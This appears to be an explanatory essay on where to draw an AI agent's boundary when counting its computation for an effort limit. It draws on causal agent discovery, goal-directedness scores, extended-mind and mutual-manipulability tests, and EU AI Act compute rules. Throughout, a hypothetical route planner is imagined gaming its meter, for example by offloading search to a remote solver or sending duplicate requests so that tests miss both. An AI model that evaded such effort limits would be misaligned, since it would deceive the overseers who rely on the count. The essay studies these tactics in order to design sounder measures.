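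They also prove that a group as a whole can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the rules inside it respond to changes in other rules. The proof assumes that the simpler model keeps every distinction among the group's inputs, and that each of the simpler model's possible rule changes corresponds to a change in the detailed model. Under these assumptions, drawing a boundary around two programs with fixed rules doesn't make them an adaptive agent.

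### The choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues assume that someone has already chosen the variables. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), published after the paper had appeared in a journal, adds that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The 2022 abstract did not include this qualification.

In their own example, the choice of variables changes which one counts as the decision and which as the utility. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its reading is either correct or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the reading is its utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out only the correctness of the reading, the blueprint is still a decision, but the thermometer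 becomes its utility.

The same thing happens if the engineer records the routes and profits but not the planner's requests. The records then show the route changing when the contract changes, with no request in between. The algorithm therefore labels the route a decision, and the solver looks like an agent, even though it carries out the planner's requests and was part of the environment when the graph included them.

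Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that we know how to measure and change, and whose values don't logically rule one another out. For example, "route length" and "route is under 100 kilometres" should not both be variables, because no experiment could set them independently. This advice excludes some bad graphs but doesn't narrow the choice to one.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise a further problem. The discovery algorithm requires each node to be labelled as a variable or a mechanism, but Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes something a mechanism. We can describe essentially the same mouse with or without separate mechanism nodes, and the algorithm finds an agent only if those nodes are included.

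Repetition partly solves this problem. Kenton and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first, so when the rounds are merged, the graph has a link from the reward's mechanism to the policy. A route planner that runs every day could provide this kind of evidence, but for a decision it makes only once, an engineer would have to rerun the program or reason about what it would have done.

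### Whether training and design count

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on whether we include the process that created it. If a heater starts cooling the room instead of warming it, a thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is.

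Suppose the planner's code never reads the contract, so developers must retrain it whenever the terms change. The running program then fails the test, and only the program together with its training passes. If training took 10^20 operations, including them would raise the count for one route from 10^12 to about 10^20, a factor of 100 million. Dividing the training operations among all the routes the planner ever produces would reduce this figure, but the definition doesn't include this step.

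Modern language models make this distinction harder to draw. A model with fixed weights can read that the contract has changed and immediately ask for a different route. If the graph includes the contract's text as a variable, the model is applying the same rule to a new input, but if we leave the text out, its rule appears to change. A test that classifies every model with fixed weights as a non-agent would miss much of the adaptation that matters, so an engineer would do better to treat learning from the prompt as part of how the model sets its policy.

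### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Even a slight response can be enough for the labelling algorithm to classify something as a decision. MacDermott and colleagues replace this yes-or-no classification with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random.

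Their mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8. To calculate the score, we find the most random policy for each level of success the mouse could have, then pick the one that best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour. Here, that policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

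In a test on a small grid, an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and wind sometimes blew it off course. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 18.9 when it was four, since more policies reach a larger goal by luck. But when the algorithm could choose the goal that best explained the behaviour, the policy for the four-square goal scored 35.4. That policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares explained its behaviour better.

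This supports an objection in Rajcic and Søgaard (2025). *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that we can't generally distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it, and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. It also argues that the calculation becomes intractable when agents respond to one another, as two mice competing for the same cheese would. The point about specificity is less serious for the route planner, because its developers wrote its objective and can measure its behaviour against it. The point about intractability applies directly if the planner works with a remote agent that is also trying to predict the planner's actions.

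The score can also confuse a lack of ability with a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, if random choices earn 12 points, the model earns 15 and its abilities should allow 18, the score is 0.5. The researchers estimated the models' abilities from separate tests of the skills each task needed. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of a full score on some tasks, often because they took fewer measurements than when they only had to estimate a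 height.

An effort penalty is supposed to make an agent leave some of its abilities unused, so it should lower this score. If the planner's meter reading fell by a factor of a thousand while its score stayed the same, we couldn't tell from the score whether the planner had become more efficient or had moved its search to another machine.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which are meant to detect goal-related information in a model's internal activity. The agent in that study coped well with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant features that resembled a goal affected its behaviour. Probes could show that a program represents a goal, but counting the operations it uses to pursue that goal is a separate problem.

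### Inferring an agent from its interference

*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) starts with a causal model that contains no agent and looks for signs that one has interfered. In its example, the weather and a heater both affect the temperature of a room, and nothing in the model connects the weather to the heater. Yet in the records, the heater is on whenever the weather is bad and off whenever it is good, and the room is always warm. If the model is right, something is adjusting the heater to control the temperature.

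Compagno and Zennaro call this an intentional intervention. An ordinary intervention sets the heater to a fixed value, while an intentional one sets it according to what the temperature would have been without any intervention. They represent this with a structural final model, which connects two copies of the causal model that have the same background conditions. The first copy describes what would have happened without the agent, and the second describes what did happen. An arrow runs from the temperature in the first copy to the heater in the second.

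Using two copies avoids a loop in which the heater and the temperature each determine the other. Compagno and Zennaro argue that adding an intention to the model as an ordinary variable creates such loops and blurs the difference between how a system works by itself and under an agent's control. Their approach assumes that the agent knows the causal structure and acts before background conditions such as the weather change much.

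This method can detect an agent without an experiment, but only if the original model is correct. If the model wrongly omitted an arrow from the weather to the heater, that error would explain the records equally well. The method can also miss agents whose interference leaves no unexpected dependence. A thermostat would leave the same records as a person, so the method would detect an agent where Kenton and colleagues find none.

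Compagno and Zennaro also show how to identify which effect of an action an agent is after. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage. If changing how much pleasure it gives changes how much people smoke, while changing the damage does not, they smoke for the pleasure. Similarly, calling the solver both produces a route and keeps the meter reading low. An engineer could extend the meter to the solver's machine without changing the routes the solver returns. If the planner then stopped calling the solver, that would be good evidence that it had called the solver to keep its reading low.

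### The three tests applied to causal intervention

The procedure by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to singling out one boundary than Markov blankets or Cartesian frames do. If its assumptions hold, each set of variables and mechanisms has one correct answer about which variables are decisions and which agent makes them. Two engineers who choose different variables can still get different answers, as in the solver example when the records leave out requests.

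Changing the contract can help distinguish a planner that searches from a table of the best routes under the old contract. The planner would find new routes, while the table would keep returning the old ones. But a larger table could hold the best routes for both contracts and pass the same test, so we can't tell from the response how many operations a program uses.

A mechanism node also has no location. The rule behind the planner's request might run on two processes, read from the notes file and have an identical copy on a standby machine. The graph represents all of this as one node, so we can know that the request is a decision without knowing which hardware or operations to count. To find out, we would have to intervene on the individual components.

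The planner can also change what the procedure finds by handing control to its scheduling script. If the engineer changes the contract after the planner has written the script, the script runs as before and seems unconnected to the planner's goal. If the engineer changes it earlier, the planner writes a different script, which reveals the connection. But the planner's developers would also have written different code if the contract had changed earlier still, and the procedure has no rule for how far back to go.

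If the planner's penalty covers only machines whose rules adapt to the firm's profit, it can avoid the penalty even more simply by sending its searches to solvers whose rules don't. All the labels would be correct, but the count would still omit 10^15 operations.

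## Testing whether a tool, notebook or helper is part of the agent

To count the route planner's operations, we need to know whether the notes file, the solver and the operator are parts of the planner or just things it uses. The causal definition of an agent by Kenton and colleagues doesn't settle this. Philosophers have long debated the same question about human minds, and one of their answers is an experimental test that an engineer could try on a program.

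### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. If they are right, the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

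Their general rule is known as the parity principle. If we would count a process as thinking when it happened inside someone's head, we should also count it as thinking when it happens outside. They don't extend this to every reference book, and they list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
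- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They consider the last feature debatable, since a person can perhaps acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. They also allow that another person could serve the same role as the notebook. For example, a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about which meals the customer likes.

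The planner's notes file has all four features, or close equivalents, if the planner checks the file before every search, uses the entries without rechecking them and wrote them itself. An entry that the operator typed in lacks the last feature. But these features concern stored information, and the file performs no operations. For the solver, which does perform operations, the parity principle matters more. If the same search ran on the planner's own machine, we would attribute it to the planner without hesitation, so by this principle we should also attribute the solver's 10^15 operations to the planner.

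### Letting the computer turn the shape

Clark and Chalmers draw on a study of people who did some of their thinking by acting on the world. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded the timing of every keystroke as people played the video game Tetris. Shapes fall one at a time down a screen 10 squares wide and 30 high, and the player tries to fill complete rows by moving each shape sideways, rotating it by 90 degrees or dropping it. *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action*, an earlier paper on the game, used data from more than 30 people playing six games.

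If players decided where a shape should go and only then rotated it, a shape with four orientations would need 1.5 rotations on average, but players rotated such shapes more than that. They also started early, sometimes before the whole shape had appeared on the screen. They were more likely to do this when the visible part could have belonged to several shapes, and rotating it revealed the rest 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner.

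Rotating a shape on the screen took as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio estimated that rotating it mentally took 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. This estimate is rough because it comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether two shapes were identical or mirror images, and their response times included recognizing the shapes and pressing a button.

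Before about 1% of drops, Tetris players also moved the shape to the side wall and back. Experts dropped these shapes from an average of 20 squares above the landing place, compared with 16 for ordinary drops. Moving to the wall is hard to explain as an attempt to place the shape, because it takes the shape away from its target, but it lets the player count columns before a long drop, when a mistake is most likely. Kirsh and Maglio call such moves epistemic actions because their main purpose is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable.

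The players let the computer rotate the shapes because it was quicker, not to hide any effort. A count of only the work done in their heads would still have missed those rotations. The planner could likewise come to rely on the solver simply because calling it uses few resources.

### Being connected and being a part

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, reject the extended mind and hold that human thinking happens only in the brain. Their best-known objection is that something can be coupled to a process without being part of it. Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, report that critics call confusing the two the coupling-constitution fallacy. Both sides agree that people usually need pencil and paper to multiply large numbers. It doesn't follow that the pencil is part of their thinking, just as a generator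 isn't part of the toaster it powers.

Without this distinction, it is hard to limit what counts as part of the agent. Gillett and colleagues (2022) describe the danger of "cognitive bloat", in which the mind expands to include everything that causally influences it. Counting everything the planner causes leads to the same problem.

Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking must involve representations whose meaning nobody has assigned from outside. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, replies that there is no accepted account of which things have such meanings, as Adams and Aizawa admit. The proposal would also be awkward to use for counting an agent's computation. Programmers assigned the meanings of the planner's variables, so the planner's own search might not qualify as thinking.

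Herbert Simon and John Haugeland propose drawing boundaries where interactions are weak compared with those on either side. This would separate the planner from the solver, since they exchange only a short request and a route. Kaplan objects that the strength of an interaction doesn't show what is part of a system. The toaster is strongly coupled to its electricity supply, but the supply isn't part of the toaster. Computers that share a large calculation can be separate components however quickly or slowly they exchange data.

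### Changing the part and changing the whole

Kaplan prefers a test called mutual manipulability, which the philosopher Carl Craver published in 2007 and based on how neuroscientists find the parts of a mechanism. Under this test, a component is part of a performance if changing either one changes the other.

Kaplan illustrates the two directions with experiments on monkeys' sense of touch. In the 1960s, researchers worked top-down, starting the whole performance and watching a component. They applied a vibration to a monkey's skin and found neurons that fired in time with it. In 1998, another team worked bottom-up by changing a component and watching the performance. They trained monkeys to compare two vibrations, then replaced one with electrical stimulation of the same kind of neuron. The monkeys compared the two just as well as before. Together, the results are strong evidence that the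 neurons are part of the mechanism.

The test needs no theory of what thinking is, so Kaplan can use it outside the head and outside psychology. Changing the strength of gravity alters how people reach for objects, but reaching doesn't alter gravity, so gravity is a background condition. A bluefin tuna swims faster by using swirls of water that it makes with its tail. Removing the swirls would slow the tuna, and swimming produces them, so they are part of how it swims. Large ocean currents also affect its speed, but it can't change them, so they are background conditions.

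Otto's notebook probably passes the test too. If someone changes the address in it, Otto walks to the wrong street, and if someone gives Otto things to remember, he writes them in it. Kaplan calls this result provisional because it comes from a thought experiment.

Kaplan is less consistent about what follows when something fails the test. He says that passing is sufficient but not necessary for being a part, so failing doesn't prove that something isn't a part. Yet he uses failure to exclude gravity and, in another example, the surface a gecko climbs.

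### Four candidates for parts of the planner

To run the test on the route planner, we first have to choose a performance. The obvious choice is producing tomorrow's route from a list of deliveries.

| Component | Change the component | Change the list of deliveries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | False entries lead to a different route | The planner reads and writes different entries | Part |
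| Remote solver | A false answer leads to a different route | The solver runs a different search | Part, when the planner calls it |
| Power supply | Cutting the power stops the planning, but extra power does not improve the route | A harder search draws more current | Background condition, but a close case |
| Human operator | A false answer leads to a different route | The operator considers different roads | Part, when the planner asks a question |

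The result for the notes file depends on which of its properties we track. If the planner only reads the file while planning, the file's contents stay the same whatever the deliveries are, and only the pattern of reads changes. The same is true of a fixed road map on the same disk.

The power supply is harder to classify than gravity, because it responds to the planner's work. Kaplan classifies the heart and lungs as background conditions for recognizing objects, because stopping them prevents recognition but stimulating them doesn't change what a person recognizes. Extra power doesn't normally change the planner's route either. But some processors run faster with a higher power limit, and a planner with a deadline could then search further and find a better route. Misclassifying the power supply would hardly affect the count, though, because it does almost no computing.

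The solver is the most important case. This test includes its 10^15 operations in the count, whereas the causal definition left them out because the solver has no goal of its own. The operator also passes the test, which is useful to an investigator assigning responsibility but adds no operations to the count.

Strictly speaking, these are parts of the route-finding, not of the planner. If we chose a different performance, such as deciding whether to call the solver, the search that follows would not be part of it. This is an advantage for someone who wants to limit search.

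### Why nobody can change only the whole

Craver borrowed the ideal intervention from the theory of causation. Such an intervention changes one thing to see its effect on another, and it may affect the second only through the first. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) summarize an objection that Baumgartner and various co-authors have made since 2016. The objection is that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to see the effect on its parts, because a whole can't change unless some of its parts change.

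Suppose an engineer gives the planner a longer list of deliveries to see whether the solver does more computation. The list changes the planner's memory, which changes the request, which changes the solver's search. Route-finding consists of these steps, so it can't also be a separate cause that acts on them. The top-down half of the test therefore can't be carried out as Craver stated it. Since nothing can pass the test, nothing is a part if passing is necessary, and the test never identifies a part if passing is only sufficient.

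Baumgartner and Wilutzky apply the objection to Kaplan's argument and then try a weaker version of the test, which allows interventions that affect the whole and its parts together. They conclude that experiments can show that a physical process is not part of thinking, but can't prove that it is. They therefore call how far thinking extends "an inherently pragmatic matter", to be settled by considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power.

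Their argument assumes that thinking is not reducible to the physical processes behind it. That assumption is much less natural for the route planner, whose route-finding seems to be just the steps that carry it out. An engineer has also accepted already that the purpose of the count will settle some questions.

In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel defends the mutual manipulability test against the charge of inconsistency. But in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, she concludes that the test alone can't settle whether thinking extends beyond the brain.

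### A revised test with a start and an end

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, accept that a whole and its parts can't cause each other, and rewrite the test to avoid implying that they do. They treat a performance as a process that runs from a starting condition to an end result. An experimenter no longer has to intervene on the whole process, only to set its starting condition. A component is part of the process if it lies causally between the start and the end. Three experiments together can show this:

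- Start the process while blocking the component, and check that the end result changes or fails to appear.
- Stimulate the component directly, and check that the end result appears.
- Start the process normally, and check that the component is active when the end result appears.

The component's activity must also be of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all three experiments. Craver and colleagues explain why with a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. A light touch makes a certain neuron fire. Stimulating that neuron to fire extremely fast can kill it, but a light touch never makes it fire that fast, so the two findings together wouldn't show that the neuron's death is part of the worm's response to touch.

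The route planner's task starts when the delivery list arrives and ends when the route is finished. An engineer would block the solver, send it a typical request directly, and then watch it during normal planning.

Blocking the solver doesn't change the end result, because the planner then searches on its own machine and returns an equally good route. Craver and colleagues describe the same problem with kidneys. A person who loses one kidney can still regulate the concentration of the blood because the other takes over, but both kidneys were part of the process. The engineer could include the meter reading in the end result, since blocking the solver raises the reading from 10^12 to 10^15. Or the engineer could disable local search during the experiment, so that blocking the solver leaves the planner without a route.

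The revised test also misses parts that don't change while the process runs. Craver and colleagues' example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal shaft turns. The bicycle can't work without it, but pedalling doesn't change it, and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket. The planner's road map is similar. Craver and colleagues therefore present their test as sufficient but not necessary for being a part.

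One of Baumgartner and Casini's three main complaints about the revision is that it turns parthood into a kind of causation, although Craver had wanted to keep the two apart. This matters to philosophers of explanation, but it matters little to an engineer who wants to find the computation that happens between the delivery list and the route.

Their complaint that the test can't exclude anything is more serious. A component that fails the test may still be a part of the agent that the experiments missed. Counting the agent's computation requires excluding some components as well as including others, because otherwise every program on the planner's machine remains a candidate.

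They also show that a component can pass all the experiments without carrying influence from start to end. Their example is abstract, but the planner could behave similarly. Suppose that at night the planner sends each delivery list to the solver but ignores the answers. During the day, the solver works through a fixed schedule, and the planner uses the results. An engineer who watched the solver at night would see that a new list sets it to work. One who blocked or stimulated it during the day would see the route change, even though a delivery list never affects the route through the solver.

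The remedy is to keep the background conditions the same throughout. Baumgartner and Casini recommend an established causal test, in which the experimenter blocks every other path from start to end and checks whether changing the start still changes the end. In ideal conditions, this test can show that something isn't a component as well as that it is, and it would also give the right answer about the kidneys. It still wouldn't detect the bottom bracket, because pedalling doesn't affect it. Baumgartner and Casini don't think the bracket lies causally between the pedalling and the movement.

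Their own theory of parthood differs from both versions of Craver's test. In *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, Şerban and Holm say that, on this theory, we infer that components are part of a whole because that best explains why nobody can separate changes in them from changes in the whole.

### Applying the three tests to the planner's parts

Mutual manipulability doesn't single out one boundary, because each performance has its own parts. Sunday's search, for example, is part of producing the whole week's routes but not of producing Tuesday's. But once an engineer has fixed the performance, the variables and the background conditions, the experiments leave less choice about where to draw the boundary than nested Markov blankets, which allowed one around half of the planner.

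It also reveals computation inside the boundary better than the other accounts do, because the experimenter intervenes on components instead of only observing the output. Interrupting a search halfway through shows that the later steps matter, while a planner that looks up its route in a table has no such steps to interrupt. The experiments can identify the processes whose operations an engineer should log, but they don't count those operations.

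The planner can't keep the solver's operations out of the count by handing control of the solver to a scheduling script. If the script passes on the deliveries and the planner uses the answer, the script and the solver both lie between the delivery list and the route, whichever program called the solver. The planner could avoid the count more effectively by sending the same request to two solvers, so that blocking either one would leave the route unchanged. An engineer who tested them one at a time might then exclude both, although together they would perform 2 × 10^15 operations.

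### A solver with a thousand customers

So far, the solver has worked only for the planner. Suppose instead that it serves 1,000 customers a day, including the planner, and performs 10^15 operations for each, or 10^18 in total. If we treat the whole machine as one component, it passes the test for every customer, so all 10^18 operations would count toward each customer's total, even though the planner's request changes only a thousandth of that work.

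A better choice is to treat each search as a separate component. The planner's request starts one search, and the planner's route depends on that search but not on the other 999. This gives the planner 10^15 operations, as before. The operator's ten minutes on the planner's question can likewise be part of the planner's route-finding, even if the operator spends the rest of the day helping other programs.

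Some of the solver's work isn't done for any one customer. Suppose it performs 10^17 operations each night to prepare an index of the road network, which it uses in every search. Damaging the index would change the planner's route, but the planner's deliveries don't change the index. The index is like the ocean current that carries the tuna, while the search for the planner's route is like the swirls the tuna makes with its tail. Kaplan would therefore treat the index as a background condition, and the revised test doesn't settle its status. Neither gives a reason to count a thousandth of the work, or 10^14 operations, as the planner's, though that might seem fair.

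Saved answers can also lead to an undercount. Suppose the planner and another customer need the same route, and the solver searches for it once and sends the result to both. If either had not asked, the other's request would still have started the search. An engineer who removed one request at a time would find that neither made a difference to the solver's work, and might attribute none of the search's 10^15 operations to either customer.

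## Turning a boundary into a count of operations

We turn a boundary into a number by adding up the operations of every component inside it. If other agents also use a component, we have to choose how many of its operations to include. Experiments such as the mutual manipulability test can help identify the components, but they don't determine how much of a shared component to count.

### Where a language-model agent could end

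Many AI agents today consist of a language model and several other programs. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides such an agent into three parts. The learned core is the language model, which reads and writes text. The runtime is an ordinary program that controls the model. The tools are programs that search databases, run code or act on the world in other ways.

These parts work in a loop. The runtime writes a prompt containing the user's goal, a description of each tool and any earlier results. The model outputs some reasoning and a request to use a tool. The runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the loop reaches a stopping condition.

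The paper calls the interface between the model and the runtime the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' separation of mind and body. Only text and structured requests cross this interface, and developers can log all of them, so it is a convenient place for a meter. But the runtime determines when to stop, how often to retry and what earlier information the model receives. If a runtime makes 1,000 calls, each for one candidate route, and keeps the shortest, the task involves a lot of search even though each call involves little. Limiting the operations in each call would therefore not limit the total search.

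A boundary around the model alone would also leave out much of what we usually call thinking. Otto kept his memories in a notebook but still decided for himself what to do with them. In a language-model agent, the runtime may both manage the memory and help choose the actions.

The division between model and runtime can shift too. Developers increasingly train models on long sequences of tool use and reward good results, and a model can then learn for itself when to stop or try again. If a model learns to compare the 1,000 routes within one long response, the count for a single call rises about a thousandfold, although the whole task takes roughly as much computation as before. Companies may also sell the model and the runtime as one product, so that customers never see the interface between them.

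There are at least five places to draw the line, and each of these boundaries contains the one above it.

| Boundary | What it adds | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One model call | The operations that turn one prompt into one response | The rest of the task |
| The model and its runtime | Every model call in the task, and the runtime's own operations | The work of the tools |
| Those plus tools | Database searches, calculations and other programs that the runtime starts | Other agents and outside services |
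| Those plus subordinate agents and remote services | The helpers' own model calls and tools | Everything that happened before the task |
| All of that plus a share of training | Part of the computation that produced the models | Human work, and research that led nowhere |

Moving from the first boundary to the second can change the count greatly. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) cites a benchmark whose realistic tasks averaged one million tokens and 90 tool calls. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for each parameter (a number that training adjusts). A model with 10^11 parameters would use about 2 × 10^17 operations on such a task if it processed each token once, or about 2 × 10^15 per call if it made 90 calls of equal length.

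Tokens tell us nothing about the third boundary, because a tool call could add two numbers or plan routes for a whole country. TokenOps, a system that Microsoft described in 2026, limits the cost of a whole agent run, but its cost formula includes only the tokens that go into and out of the model. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does include tools in its formula for an agent's energy use:

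Energy = (model calls + tool calls × tool weight) × energy of one model call

The tool weight is the energy of a tool call relative to that of a model call. A single weight is reasonable if an agent's tools are similar, but it would be misleading for an agent that used both a calculator and the route planner's solver.

Researchers rarely measure the wider boundaries. According to *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), most studies of AI models' energy use during inference measure it per token or per request, not per task. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) lists as an open research question how to attribute an agent's energy use to its planning, memory, tools and messages.

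### The route planner's count

We can work out the route planner's count under each boundary. Suppose training the planner and the solver together took 10^21 operations, and we spread these evenly over a million jobs. Each job's share is 10^21 ÷ 10^6 = 10^15 operations.

| Boundary | Planner searches locally | Planner calls the solver |
|---|---|---|
| The metered machine | 10^15 | 10^12 |
| The metered machine and the solver | 10^15 | 1.001 × 10^15 |
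| Both, plus a share of training | 2 × 10^15 | 2.001 × 10^15 |

Calling the solver gives the lower count only under the first boundary. Including training doubles the count but doesn't change the difference between the two options, because every job carries the same share. If an effort penalty used the widest count, the training share would therefore lower the planner's score equally for either option and give it no extra reason to search less. The share could still affect other decisions, such as whether to take on a small job or which of two models to use.

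Each job's share depends on how many jobs we expect. If the programs handle 1,000 jobs, the share is 10^18 operations, and almost everything else in the count is tiny by comparison. If they handle a billion, it falls to 10^12. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) uses the same method for energy, assigning 1/G of the training energy to each of G uses, and notes that this share becomes negligible for widely used models. But nobody knows G until the model goes out of use, so the count for an early job relies on a forecast.

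Whether to include training depends on the purpose of the count. Someone who wants to limit today's search can leave training out, because no choice the planner makes today can change it. A buyer comparing two planners may want to include it, since heavy training can replace some of the search a planner would otherwise do for each job. Last Sunday's search can do the same when its results are in the notes file.

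### When two agents share a helper

Suppose the haulage firm also has a timetabling program, which gives customers their expected delivery times, and the planner and the timetabler both use the solver. The solver first uses 6 × 10^14 operations to calculate the driving times between all the addresses, which both programs need. It then uses 4 × 10^14 operations to find the planner's route and 2 × 10^14 to produce the timetable. Serving only the planner would take 10^15 operations and serving only the timetabler would take 8 × 10^14, but serving both takes 1.2 × 10^15.

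If we count every operation that each program's answer depends on, the two counts add up to 1.8 × 10^15 operations, although the solver performed only 1.2 × 10^15. This double counts the operations used to compute the driving times, because both answers depend on them. There are several other ways to divide the operations between the programs.

| Rule | Planner's charge | Timetabler's charge | Sum of the charges |
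|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge | 10 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^14 | 18 × 10^14 |
| Equal split | 6 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^14 | 12 × 10^14 |
| Marginal cost | 4 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Shapley value | 7 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^14 | 12 × 10^14 |

An equal split is simple, but here it charges the timetabler for some of the planner's own search.

A program's marginal cost is the number of operations the solver would have avoided if that program had not made its request. Without the planner, the solver would still have needed 8 × 10^14 operations for the timetabler, so the planner's marginal cost is 4 × 10^14 operations. This rule assigns the work of calculating driving times to neither program, because the solver would have calculated them for either program alone.

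A program's Shapley value is the number of operations it adds, averaged over every order in which the programs could have arrived. The planner adds 10 × 10^14 operations if it comes first and 4 × 10^14 if it comes second, for an average of 7 × 10^14. With n programs there are n! possible orders, too many to check for a thousand customers. But when the work consists of separate steps, as it does here, we get the same answer by dividing each step's operations equally among the programs that need that step.

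Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The charges add up to the total, two participants that always add the same cost pay the same, a participant that never adds any cost pays nothing, and the charges for two separate bills add up to the charges for the combined bill.

These conditions suit billing, but the first is a poor fit for an effort limit. If 1,000 programs needed the same driving times, the planner's share of that step would fall from 3 × 10^14 operations to 6 × 10^11, even though the same search had gone into its route. An effort limit should therefore use the full charge. Marginal cost is useful for deciding whether to allow one more request.

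An undercount can also occur when agents work together. While testing TokenOps, Microsoft ran a research agent that passed its findings to a summarizing agent, with a limit of $2 for the whole run. Each agent counted only its own spending and compared it with the full $2, so together they could have spent $4 without either count exceeding the limit. Microsoft fixed this by recording all spending in one shared ledger, which each agent's program reads before making another call.

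### How the European Commission counts training

Institutions that need a count usually settle these questions by choosing a boundary and publishing it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and some of these duties depend on how much computation went into training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with fractional parts). If training took more than 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties.

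The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count these operations. The general rule for the higher threshold is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the training of any earlier models whose weights went into the new one. It also includes generating artificial training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 is counted.

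Developers need not count:

- generating artificial data that is publicly accessible
- tests of the model that don't improve it
- research that contributes only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments
- training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older one
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training
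- recalculating intermediate results to save memory

Excluding a parent model's training can greatly lower the count. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 5 × 10^25 operations, uses 2 × 10^24 more to generate private training data with it, and trains a smaller model on that data with 10^24. The smaller model's count is 3 × 10^24, well below the higher threshold, but including the parent's training would raise it to 5.3 × 10^25, well above that threshold. If the developer had instead started the new model from the parent's weights, the parent's training would count, even though the new model gets much of its ability from the parent in both cases.

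Developers can estimate the number of operations, C, from their hardware or from the model. The hardware formula is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's maximum number of operations per second and U is the fraction of that maximum achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. If each chip can perform at most 3 × 10^14 operations per second and achieves 50% of that, the total is about 10^23 operations. For many language models, developers can instead use C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

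The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 11.7 × 10^24, which is above the higher threshold.

The computation that an agent uses after training doesn't count towards either threshold, unless it generates training data. In a separate set of answers, the European Commission says that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is an "AI system". This is a legal version of the division between model and runtime, and the thresholds apply only to the model.

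The Commission doesn't claim that its line marks where training really ends. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission describing training computation as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and reports that the lower threshold rose from a proposed 10^22 to 10^23 after a public consultation.

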